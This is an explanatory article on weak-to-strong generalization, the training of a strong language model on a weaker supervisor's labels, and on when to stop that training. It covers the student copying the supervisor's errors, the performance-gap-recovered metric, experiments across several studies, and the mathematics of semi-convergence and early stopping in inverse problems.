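# When to stop training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

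## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model, trained on labels from a less capable model or person, becomes more accurate than the source of its labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect and showed it in a family of OpenAI's language models. The less capable model or person is called the weak supervisor, and the model being trained is the strong student. The supervisor's answers, right or wrong, are the weak labels, and the correct answers are the ground truth.

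The student's improvement over its supervisor can be temporary. A student that trains for long enough on weak labels also learns the supervisor's mistakes, and its accuracy may drop back towards the supervisor's. Whoever trains the student has to choose when to stop without seeing the ground truth. Mathematicians who reconstruct images from noisy measurements have long faced a similar choice and have rules for making it.

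### Why the supervisor may be the weaker party

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to steer a language model. People rate the model's outputs, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high ratings. The method depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run. A developer could still train on the reviewer's ratings, but many of them would be wrong.

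That example has become less remote since 2023. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes models that already generate vast amounts of code and help develop their successors. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) similarly start from the observation that, as models approach and sometimes pass human performance on complex tasks, developers can no longer assume that human labels are reliable.

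### The experiment in three steps

A direct test of the problem is awkward. If people cannot judge a model's answers, they cannot judge whether the training worked either. Burns and colleagues therefore replaced the human supervisor with a small model and chose tasks with known answers. They began with pretrained models, which had already learned from a large body of general data, and fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further on one task. The procedure has three steps:

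1. Fine-tune a small model on ground truth. This model becomes the weak supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label examples that it did not train on, and fine-tune a large model on those labels alone. This model is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the large model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task with good labels.

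The tasks were 22 language datasets recast as two-way choices, a collection of chess puzzles, and the human preference data used for ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts the reply a person would prefer out of several. For the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. Without the split, the supervisor would label questions whose answers it had already seen, and its labels would be more accurate than those it could produce for new questions.

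Burns and colleagues suggest that a large student model can do better than its labels because it already has a good internal grasp of the task from pretraining. The weak labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities the task calls for, and quite inaccurate labels may be enough for that.

The same researchers name two gaps in the analogy. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, which would make a human supervisor's mistakes easy to imitate. Today's large models, by contrast, have had no special practice at predicting small models. Second, human-written text in the pretraining data already contains much of the knowledge that the experiment tries to draw out. Both gaps make the experiment easier than the real case. The first matters most for stopping, because a student that learns the supervisor's errors easily could start copying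 them sooner.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues score a student by its performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If a supervisor has 60% accuracy, its student has 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the gap is 30 points and the student has closed 15 of them, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Error rates give the same PGR, since (40 − 25) / (40 − 10) = 0.5.

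Plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovers part of the gap, but how much depends heavily on the task. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. On the reward-modelling data, students usually recovered only about 10%.

Some later scores are far higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report of the Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the ground truth and returned a PGR, which isn't possible for someone who has only weak labels. When the researchers applied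 one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

PGR compares the student with the supervisor, so it also doesn't account for how good the student was before training. In one comparison that Uzunoğlu and colleagues report, averaged over five question-answering benchmarks, the supervisor scored 43.1% and the student scored 73.8% before any training on the task. Training on a random selection of weak labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, while training on ground truth raised it to 81.2%. That gives a PGR of 0.83, but the student's PGR would have been 0.81 before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the untrained student, and by that measure the weak labels produced only 12% of the improvement that ground truth did. A high PGR is therefore weak evidence that training stopped at the right time.

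### Two curves over training

Some notation makes the stopping problem exact. Write f* for the ground truth, f_w for the weak supervisor and f_t for the student after training time t. Each is a function from inputs to answers. Three distances between them matter:

- the misfit, ‖f_t − f_w‖, which is how far the student's outputs are from the weak labels;
- the error, ‖f_t − f*‖, which is how far they are from the ground truth;
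- the noise level, δ = ‖f_w − f*‖, which is how far the weak labels themselves are from the ground truth.

The double bars stand for a typical difference over all inputs, which for numerical outputs is the root mean squared difference. For class labels, the share of items on which two sets of answers differ can be used instead.

Training pushes the misfit down, because matching the weak labels is the only thing it rewards. The developer can watch that curve. The error is the curve that matters, and the developer cannot see it. It may fall at first, as the student picks up the task, and later rise. The two are linked, because the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third:

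δ − misfit ≤ error ≤ δ + misfit

As the misfit shrinks to zero, both ends of this range approach δ. A student that matches its supervisor on every input therefore has the same error as the supervisor. If the student's error was lower earlier in training, it must have risen since.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor gets 60 right. At some point in training, the student's score has risen to 75, made up of 57 of those 60 questions and 18 of the 40 that the supervisor gets wrong. The student therefore disagrees with the supervisor on 21 questions, and is wrong on 3 of them and right on 18. Training treats all 21 disagreements as mistakes. If the student learns to match the supervisor on every one, it gains 3 correct answers, loses 18, and finishes on 60.

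A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels first learns the task and then, if training continues too long, comes to copy the supervisor, so training can stop too early or too late. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, found this in a very wide network with no pretraining and unlimited weak labels, a setting simple enough to analyse completely. With a well-chosen stopping time, the network's error fell far below the supervisor's, but when training continued to the end, the network reproduced the supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports the same order of events for pretrained students, which pass the supervisor quickly and then, after too many training steps, drift slowly back towards its level. A student with a poor enough starting point never passed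 the supervisor, so no stopping time would have helped it.

Burns and colleagues write that with infinite training data, naively fitting the weak labels should give perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. This depends on the data being infinite, because a student that perfectly fits a finite set of weak labels has matched the supervisor only on those items and may do better or worse than it elsewhere. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies the finite case, using a student that has the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor and trains to exact convergence on a limited number of fresh inputs. The paper distinguishes this case from three existing explanations for the student's advantage: greater capacity, heavier regularization (a penalty or constraint that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely), and early stopping. Early stopping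 is thus one of several possible sources of the gain, though it is the one a developer can adjust on any training run.

### Why the usual check does not catch it

Machine learning developers routinely use early stopping to decide when to end training. They divide their data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The model learns from the training set. Developers hold the validation set out of training and use it to make decisions about training, including how long it should run. They use the test set only to measure the finished model. In early stopping, they check the model against the validation set at intervals, end training when the validation score stops improving, and keep the best version.

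The routine is meant to catch overfitting, which in its ordinary form means memorising particular training examples. Memorising a wrong label for one photograph doesn't help a model label others, so its training score keeps rising while its validation score falls, and the gap between the two reveals the problem. More data usually helps, because a larger set is harder to memorise.

If a supervisor's errors follow a pattern, the student can learn that pattern as a general rule. For example, if the supervisor tends to mark long answers as correct, the student can learn to do the same, and this rule predicts the supervisor's labels on new examples as well as on old ones. If the validation labels also come from the supervisor, the validation score improves as the student gets worse. More data does not help, because it gives the student more instances of the pattern. Burns and colleagues point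 out that this kind of overfitting can begin within the first epoch (the first full pass through the training data), before the student has seen any example twice.

For the language tasks, they stopped training early, based on accuracy on held-out weak labels. This is a sensible guard against memorising, but it measures agreement with the supervisor, which is the wrong thing to maximise once the student is better than the supervisor. They also worked out when someone with the ground truth would have stopped, and called this "cheating" because the experiment imitates a situation in which nobody has the ground truth. The best time to stop is when error against the ground truth is lowest, and a usable rule has to come close to that point using only the weak labels and information from the training run.

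### What a blurred photograph has to do with it

An inverse problem is the task of inferring a cause from its noisy effects. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, give the examples of medical scanners, which reconstruct the inside of a body from measurements made outside it, and seismology, which maps the ground from earthquake waves. Their plainest example is deblurring, which recovers a sharp picture from one blurred by camera shake or poor focus.

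The obvious way to deblur a photograph is to describe the blur mathematically and undo it, which fails badly because small errors in the data become large errors in the answer. Blurring nearly erases fine detail, so undoing it has to magnify that detail enormously, and this magnifies the sensor's random noise by the same factor. Suppose the blur shrinks a fine pattern from strength 1 to 0.001, and the sensor adds noise of strength 0.01. Multiplying by 1,000 restores the pattern to strength 1 but raises the noise to 10. The resulting picture fits the photograph perfectly but is useless.

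One remedy is to fit the data iteratively and stop before the fit is complete. In *Randomized Flexible LSQR and LSMR with applications to inverse problems*, Bucci, Gazzola and Robol (2026) blurred a test image of a house, deleted some of its pixels, added 5% noise, and ran 50 steps of a standard iterative method called LSQR to reconstruct it. The reconstruction was closest to the original at step 31 and then got worse, even as it fit the data more closely. Early steps mostly recover the picture, while later steps increasingly recover the noise. Specialists call this semi-convergence, and they use the number of steps to control how much they rely on the data.

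Training the student closely resembles restoring a photograph, with the weak labels as the damaged photograph, the ground truth as the sharp original, and training time as the iterations. Someone restoring a real photograph doesn't have the original to compare with either, but often has an estimate of how noisy the measurements are. The discrepancy principle, the best-known stopping rule in the field, needs little more than this estimate. It stops the iterations as soon as the misfit has fallen to about the size of the noise, which for a student would be δ. Applying the rule to a student makes some sense, because a student that had found the ground truth exactly would still differ from the weak labels by δ, and one that matched them more closely would have to reproduce some of their errors.

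A stopping rule built for noisy measurements may not tell a developer when to stop training a strong student on weak labels, for at least two reasons. First, Bucci and colleagues assume random noise with no pattern, whereas a supervisor that always prefers the longer answer makes systematic errors. Second, the rule requires δ, the size of the supervisor's error, which may be hard to estimate well enough. An engineer can measure a sensor's noise by pointing it at something known, but there is no equivalent way to measure a supervisor's error rate on questions that nobody can grade.

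## Evidence that students absorb a supervisor's errors during training

Burns and colleagues were the first to measure how a student's accuracy changes while it trains on weak labels. Their models, all from the GPT-4 family, spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, which let them compare students only slightly more capable than their supervisors with students far more capable.

| Task | Epochs | Early stopping in the main runs | PGR gained by stopping at the ground-truth peak |
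|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | 2 | On held-out weak labels | 15 points over the end of training, 10 points over stopping by weak labels |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | None | Not reported |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | 1 | None | About 5 points over the end of training |

### Accuracy during training

In reward modelling, the student's accuracy against the ground truth usually rose throughout training when the student was only a little more capable than its supervisor. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the single epoch. Accuracy also rose and then fell on some of the language tasks.

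The typical student's final score was below its best score during training by about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks. A developer could use held-out weak labels to decide when to stop, but on the language tasks this still fell 10 points short of the peak, avoiding only about a third of the loss.

These figures are medians over all pairs of models, including pairs with small gaps, where accuracy rarely fell. When the gap was large, stopping by weak labels left accuracy 15 points below its peak on the language tasks. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions reduced that shortfall to about 5 points.

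A point of performance gap recovered (PGR) usually corresponds to much less than a point of accuracy. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 30 accuracy points apart, 15 points of PGR equal 4.5 points of accuracy. On reward modelling, though, students recovered so little of the gap that another 5 points of PGR would be a large relative improvement.

Stopping training when the student's performance peaks shows how much it would lose by training longer, but developers can't use this method in practice. Finding the peak requires correct answers, and a developer who had those could train the student on them directly.

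The measurement also slightly overstates the gains, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose a student's true accuracy stays at 75% throughout training, and each of 20 checks has a typical random error of one percentage point. The best of the 20 scores will be close to 77%, even though no stopping time was better than any other. The reported gains are therefore best read as an upper limit on what a perfect stopping rule would have added in these runs.

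For chess, the researchers published final results but didn't compare the students' peak accuracy during training with their final accuracy. Some large students trained on the labels of much weaker supervisors finished with lower accuracy than they had before any fine-tuning. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, so they already had some skill before fine-tuning. Training on weak labels clearly harmed these students, but it's unclear from the final scores whether they improved first.

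### Agreement with the supervisor

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was high on all three kinds of task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the two must share some wrong answers. For example, if the supervisor answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 79, they share at least 19 wrong answers.

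When each question has only two possible answers, the exact share follows from three other figures:

shared errors = (1 + agreement − supervisor accuracy − student accuracy) / 2

If the student in this example has 75% accuracy, the result is (1 + 0.79 − 0.60 − 0.75) / 2 = 0.22, or 22 questions.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, who had not stopped these runs early, because a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when the fine-tuning data is fairly limited.

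That result is compatible with the training curves, which fell most clearly when the student was much more capable than its supervisor. The curves compare a student with its own earlier state, while the agreement results compare different students at the end of training. For example, a large student that shares 10 errors with its supervisor at its peak might pick up 5 more by the end of training and still share fewer than a small student that shares 30 throughout.

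### Errors the two models would share anyway

A student can make the same error as its supervisor without having copied it. Some questions are hard for every model, and models that learned from similar text may fail on similar questions. A yes-or-no question also has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. Counting all 22 shared errors in the example as copied would assume that the student would have answered all of those questions correctly if it had been trained on better labels.

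This objection is strongest when the student and the supervisor are about the same size. Two such models would make many of the same mistakes even if both had trained on ground truth, so their agreement is very weak evidence of copying. The trend with size could also have a simpler explanation. Larger students make fewer mistakes of their own, so they share fewer with the supervisor, whether or not they are less prone to copying its errors.

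The ceiling model would make a good control, because it is a copy of the student trained on correct labels. Suppose it also misses 8 of the 40 questions that the supervisor got wrong. Difficulty could then explain about 8 of the 22 errors that the student shares with the supervisor, and the weak labels would explain the other 14. Burns and colleagues report the ceiling model's overall accuracy, but their agreement results don't include its accuracy on the questions that the supervisor got wrong.

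Even those 14 errors might not all be copied, since poor labels can also leave a student with too little information to learn the task. Another run could use the same number of wrong labels but scatter them at random, so there is no pattern to copy. If the student then made fewer of the supervisor's errors, the difference would be better evidence of copying.

Another useful baseline is how similar the student and supervisor are before the student sees any weak labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures this similarity for 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks, to test whether it predicts how much the student will gain. Measuring it again after training would show how much of the similarity came from training.

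The falling training curves are stronger evidence than agreement between student and supervisor, because test questions don't become harder while a student trains. If a student's accuracy falls from 75% to 70%, it is getting questions wrong that it used to get right. The difficulty of the questions can't explain that, but the training procedure might, because fine-tuning a model too long or too fast can damage it even when the labels are correct. A parallel run on ground truth would show whether the procedure or the weak labels caused the decline. If accuracy keeps improving in that run but falls in the run on weak labels, the weak labels are the cause.

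### Later experiments with weaker models as supervisors

The later experiments use models, majority votes or deliberately corrupted labels as the supervisor, not people. Many record accuracy only at the end of training, so they can't show when accuracy peaked.

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets. It set aside four datasets on which every model was almost perfect, and the student beat its supervisor on the other 21. Training lasted up to three epochs, but the researchers stopped each student according to its score on held-out weak labels. The results therefore don't show when in training the students performed best.

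The group also tried several ways to improve the student's performance. In one, the student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy trained on the new labels. This should limit the damage from overfitting, because even a copy that imitated the new labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student. Two rounds of relabelling did not consistently improve results. The group also trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activations and used them to make predictions, remove suspicious labels or replace the labels. All three generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

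EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, the students had few copied errors left to remove. But the researchers had already stopped training early, and their default objective included a term that rewards confidence, which might have reduced copying. The objective with that term did better than the standard one on 16 of the 21 datasets, too few to establish a benefit on a typical dataset. The models were also far smaller than the largest students Burns and colleagues tested.

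EleutherAI's explanation for why a student can outperform its supervisor also suggests why the student's accuracy might peak during training. Pretraining biases the student towards the truth, but the supervisor's habits predict the weak labels more accurately than the truth does. With enough training on enough labels, this evidence for the supervisor's habits should eventually outweigh the student's initial bias.

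Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, studied mathematics problems, for which the student writes out a solution. They used two benchmarks: GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, and the harder MATH. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B. After two epochs of ordinary training on the weak labels, the results were:

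| Student and benchmark | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 75.7% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 0.66 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to overfitting on wrong labels. That is plausible, since Llama 3's PGR on GSM8K rose from 0.07 to 0.99 when they kept only the labels that the supervisor produced most consistently. But they published no curve of accuracy over training, so the students may never have been more accurate than they were at the end. Some differences are also tiny, such as Llama 3's lead over its supervisor on GSM8K, which amounts to about 5 of 1,319 questions.

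The form of the labels also mattered. When the labels gave only final answers, without the working, a student scored 13.6% on GSM8K, slightly below its supervisor's 14.6%. The gap is only about 13 questions, so it could be chance. Shi and colleagues suggest that the working helps students tell which steps are right, and that students learn nothing useful from a wrong answer alone.

Other final scores suggest that the harm from weak labels varies a great deal between models. Weak labels barely improved the OLMo2-13B student of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, but labels from a supervisor with 52.6% accuracy raised their Qwen3-14B student's score from 79.4% to 86.0%, close to the 87.0% it reached with ground-truth labels. The Qwen student's accuracy can't have fallen much from any earlier peak, unless that peak was well above its ground-truth score.

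Some researchers keep training short to avoid the problem. In its reward-modelling experiments, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used hundreds of partly pretrained versions of OLMo-7B and Pythia-6.9B and trained each for a single epoch to reduce overfitting. Those experiments therefore couldn't detect a later peak in student performance. Stopping after one epoch also doesn't guarantee that training ends before the peak, since the large students of Burns and colleagues declined within one epoch. An epoch is a poor unit for limiting training because its length depends on dataset size, which was only 4,000 examples in the reward-modelling experiments.

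### How the amount of data changes the curve

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses an artificial task in which every input contains random noise and signals that reveal the correct label. The signals are all easy to learn in 40% of inputs, all hard in 30%, and a mix of both in the remaining 30%. The supervisor is a simple linear network that can use only the easy signals. It has to guess when an input has only hard signals, so its accuracy is about 85%.

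The student is a two-layer network that can learn both kinds of signal. It learns the hard ones from inputs that also contain an easy one, because the supervisor labels those inputs correctly. Oh and colleagues trained it on three different amounts of weakly labelled data:

- With 75 examples, the student fitted every weak label, but its test accuracy stayed close to the supervisor's.
- With 2,000 examples, its test accuracy rose above the supervisor's and was still above it at the end of training.
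- With 20,000 examples, its test accuracy became almost perfect early on and then fell as training continued.

More data therefore created a peak that the smaller datasets did not have. With 2,000 examples, the student can fit the wrong labels by memorising the noise in individual inputs, which does little harm to what it has learned about the signals. With 20,000, it learns the signals before it memorises much noise. At its best point it gives the true label for every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled. The correctly labelled examples then have little further effect on training because the student already fits them well, while the mislabelled ones have a large effect and may start to undo what it has learned about the hard signals. Oh and colleagues proved that the early success occurs. They observed the later decline but did not prove it, and it often took accuracy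 down to the supervisor's level or below.

Another version of the experiment used altered images of handwritten digits and measured only the final accuracy. The student finished 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points above it with 1,000, and 0.7 points above it with 2,500. These results fit the pattern in the artificial task, but they are weak evidence because, for most dataset sizes, the variation between the five runs was larger than the student's gain.

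Wrong labels don't always cause performance to peak and then decline. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), networks learned to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled photographs and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. The larger and deeper networks showed essentially no late decline and did best after memorising the random labels. Earlier theoretical work on shallow networks had concluded that fitting noisy labels eventually does harm. The two image experiments are compatible because a weak supervisor's errors may contain a rule that a network could apply to new photographs, while random labels contain no such rule.

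### Reinforcement learning on majority votes

In some recent work, a model supervises itself. It answers the same problem many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. The labels change as the model changes, so this differs somewhat from learning from a fixed supervisor. But these studies provide some of the clearest training curves, and they include the comparison against ground truth that other studies often lack.

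In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way, with 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems per step. In parallel runs, they rewarded correct answers instead. They tested the models on separate competition problems.

On DAPO, a set of 17,398 training problems, the two kinds of run improved at about the same rate at first. The majority-vote run peaked at about 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated, while the run on correct answers kept improving. A full pass through the problems takes almost 1,100 steps, so the peak came roughly halfway through the first epoch or a little earlier. The two runs differed only in how rewards were assigned, so the majority votes caused the decline.

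Performance peaked much later on a set of 12,000 MATH problems. Training on majority-vote answers at first worked as well as training on correct answers, and performance collapsed only after more than two epochs.

As accuracy on DAPO fell, the training reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to give almost the same final answer to every problem, so its answers agreed with one another. A student that copies a fixed supervisor ends up roughly as accurate as that supervisor, but nothing similar limits how far accuracy can fall when a model trains on its own votes.

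Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that many models never benefit from majority voting. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, improved reliably. Qwen2.5-3B made temporary gains on science problems and then collapsed after 500 steps, while the other models failed completely. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without correct labels works.

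Rahman and colleagues also tested fixed errors by replacing some of the correct answers in a set of 2,048 problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. When up to 30% of the answers were wrong, most models did almost as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% were wrong. Llama models got worse in both subjects once half the answers were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as quickly with wrong answers as with correct ones, so the reward did not show that the model was learning the errors.

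## Semi-convergence: why error falls and then rises in inverse problems

Training curves show that a student's accuracy can peak and then fall, but a language model is too complicated for anyone to calculate when this will happen. In a linear inverse problem, a few lines of algebra are enough. The problem has the form

y = Ax + ε

where x is the unknown cause, A is a known matrix that turns causes into effects, ε is the noise, and y is the data. For a blurred photograph, x is the sharp picture, A is the blur and y is the picture that the camera recorded. The task is to recover x from y.

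The same algebra explains semi-convergence, in which successive estimates first approach x and then move away from it.

### Why direct inversion amplifies noise

Any matrix has a set of directions, at right angles to one another, along which it does nothing more complicated than rescale. The scale factor for direction i is its singular value, σᵢ. For a blur, each direction is a pattern in the picture. Broad shapes have singular values close to 1, and the fine detail that the blur nearly erases has singular values close to 0. Along each direction, the problem reduces to ordinary arithmetic:

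yᵢ = σᵢxᵢ + εᵢ

Direct inversion divides by σᵢ:

yᵢ / σᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ / σᵢ

This recovers the true component exactly but adds the noise divided by σᵢ.

*GMRES Methods for Tomographic Reconstruction with an Unmatched Back Projector* (Hansen, Hayami and Morikuni, 2021) explains that the singular values in these problems typically decay gradually to zero with no gap, so there is no obvious place to separate safe directions from unsafe ones. Random noise has about the same strength in every direction, so εᵢ / σᵢ tends to grow as σᵢ shrinks. The components of the noise-free data shrink faster, on average, than the singular values do, a property known as the discrete Picard condition, so dividing them by σᵢ gives a solution of reasonable size. Reconstructing the image on a finer grid makes the noise worse because it adds more small singular values.

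Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that does not depend continuously on the data. The third case causes the trouble here, because a tiny change in the data y can produce a huge change in the solution x. According to *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues, 2026), researchers long overlooked ill-posed problems because they believed a better measurement setup could always fix them. Most practical inverse problems have turned out to be ill-posed.

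### Landweber iteration

Landweber iteration approaches the direct solution gradually, so its user can stop on the way. Louis Landweber introduced it in his 1951 dissertation, *An iteration formula for Fredholm integral equations of the first kind*, and applied it to the flow around long, rounded bodies. In modern terms, it is gradient descent on the squared misfit, ½‖y − Ax‖². It starts from x₀ = 0 and repeats four operations:

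1. Compute Axₜ, the data that the current estimate would produce.
2. Subtract this from y to find what the estimate has not yet explained.
3. Multiply the difference by Aᵀ, the transpose of A, which converts a difference in the data into a correction to the cause.
4. Add the correction, scaled by a step size η, to the estimate.

Together, these give

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ηAᵀ(y − Axₜ)

Along a single direction, A and Aᵀ each multiply by σ. Write λ = σ², and write z = y/σ for the answer that direct inversion would give in that direction. The update then becomes

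xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ηλ(z − xₜ)

Every step closes the same fraction, ηλ, of the remaining distance to z. After t steps from zero, a share (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the distance is left, so

xₜ = [1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ] z

The expression in square brackets is the spectral filter, the share of the component that the method has fitted by time t. It starts at 0 and rises to 1 if η is small enough to keep ηλ between 0 and 1 in every direction.

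Making the steps smaller and more numerous turns the iteration into a continuous process, in which x changes at the rate Aᵀ(y − Ax). Along one direction, the rate is λ(z − x), so the remaining distance decays exponentially:

xₜ = (1 − e^(−λt)) z

This is Showalter's method, named after D. Showalter, who wrote about computing generalized inverses in 1967 and again, with Adi Ben-Israel, in *Representation and computation of the generalized inverse of a bounded linear operator*. One unit of continuous time corresponds to 1/η Landweber steps. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, ten steps fit 65% of a component, and Showalter's method fits 63% of it by t = 1. Celisse and Wahl (2020), in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*, use the same two filters for a different task, learning a function from noisy examples.

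Both filters fit components with large λ first. Showalter's method fits half of a component by time 0.69/λ. Since λ is the square of the singular value σ, a direction with a singular value ten times smaller takes a hundred times longer to fit. Dividing by σ also amplifies noise the most in these slow directions. *Bandlimited signal reconstruction from orthogonally-projected data* (2025) describes this as a built-in protection, because the most amplified noise takes the most iterations to appear.

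Error in the slowest directions can shrink very slowly. *On spectral properties and fast initial convergence of the Kaczmarz method* (Hansen and Hochstenbach, 2026) studies Kaczmarz's method, which corrects the estimate for one measurement at a time. In an X-ray tomography example from the paper, each sweep through the data multiplies the slowest component of the error by 0.9999998937, so about 90% of that component would remain after a million sweeps. Kaczmarz's method doesn't minimise any underlying function, so the derivation above does not apply to it directly. But it also makes most of its useful progress early, which Hansen and Hochstenbach attribute to other components of the error that it removes almost completely in a single sweep.

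*Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration* (Strand, 1974) analysed a generalised version of Landweber's formula. *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (Benning and Burger, 2017) describes early stopping as one of many regularization techniques that mathematicians studied in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly by analysing each component separately, as here.

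### Unlearned signal and absorbed noise

Let γ stand for either filter. Since z = x + ε/σ, the estimate along one direction is γx + γε/σ, and its error is

xₜ − x = −(1 − γ)x + γε/σ

The term (1 − γ)x is the signal that the method has not yet learned, and γε/σ is the noise that it has already fitted. As γ rises from 0 to 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the second grows to the full amplified noise, ε/σ.

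If the noise is random and averages zero, the product of the two terms also averages zero. The expected squared error is then a simple sum over directions, where s is the typical size of the noise in each:

expected squared error = Σ(1 − γᵢ)²xᵢ² + Σγᵢ²s²/λᵢ

Statisticians call the two sums the squared bias and the variance. *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems* (Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß, 2017) uses this split for a broad family of filters, including the two above.

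A hypothetical problem with three directions shows how the sum behaves. The noise in the data has a typical size of 0.1 in each direction.

| Direction | Singular value | True component of x | Noise after division by σ | Time to fit half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 69 |
| Slow | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 6,931 |

Showalter's method then gives these expected squared errors:

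| Time | Unlearned signal | Absorbed noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| 1 | 23.4 | 0.004 | 23.4 |
| 10 | 8.37 | 0.02 | 8.39 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 0.42 | 2.62 |
| 220 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 1.92 | 2.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 41.0 | 41.1 |
| No stopping | 0 | 101 | 101 |

The total error is lowest at about t = 220. By then, the method has fitted nearly all of the fast component, 89% of the medium one and 2% of the slow one. Leaving the slow component almost untouched adds about 1 unit of squared error, while fitting it completely would add 100. Without early stopping, the result is barely better than the initial guess of zero.

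The two parts are equal at about t = 284, where the total is 1.95, only 2% above the minimum. Stopping where they are equal always gives at most twice the lowest expected squared error. Stopping earlier leaves at least as much unlearned signal, stopping later absorbs at least as much noise, and each of these is half the total at the crossing. Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues (2025), in *EarlyStopping*, call this point the balanced oracle and add a small correction for methods that move in discrete steps. It is an "oracle" because finding it requires knowing x. The discrepancy principle is an attempt to approximate it from the misfit and the noise level.

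The best number of iterations also depends on the method, so a count that works well for one method is a poor guide to when to stop another. In a tomography example from *A multi-level preconditioned Krylov method* (2013), the error was lowest after 3,000 iterations of a simple method in the same family as Landweber's, after 100 iterations of a faster method, and after 14 iterations of a further accelerated version of that faster method.

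### Error in the cause and error in the effect

The errors so far have been errors in the cause, x. Blanchard and colleagues call this the strong norm, ‖xₜ − x‖. The weak norm, ‖A(xₜ − x)‖, is the error in the effect, which is the difference between the data the estimate predicts and the data the true cause would produce without noise.

Noise adds much less to the error in the weak norm. Applying A multiplies each component of the error by σ, which cancels the division by σ that amplified the noise. The absorbed noise in each direction becomes γε, which is never larger than the noise in the original data.

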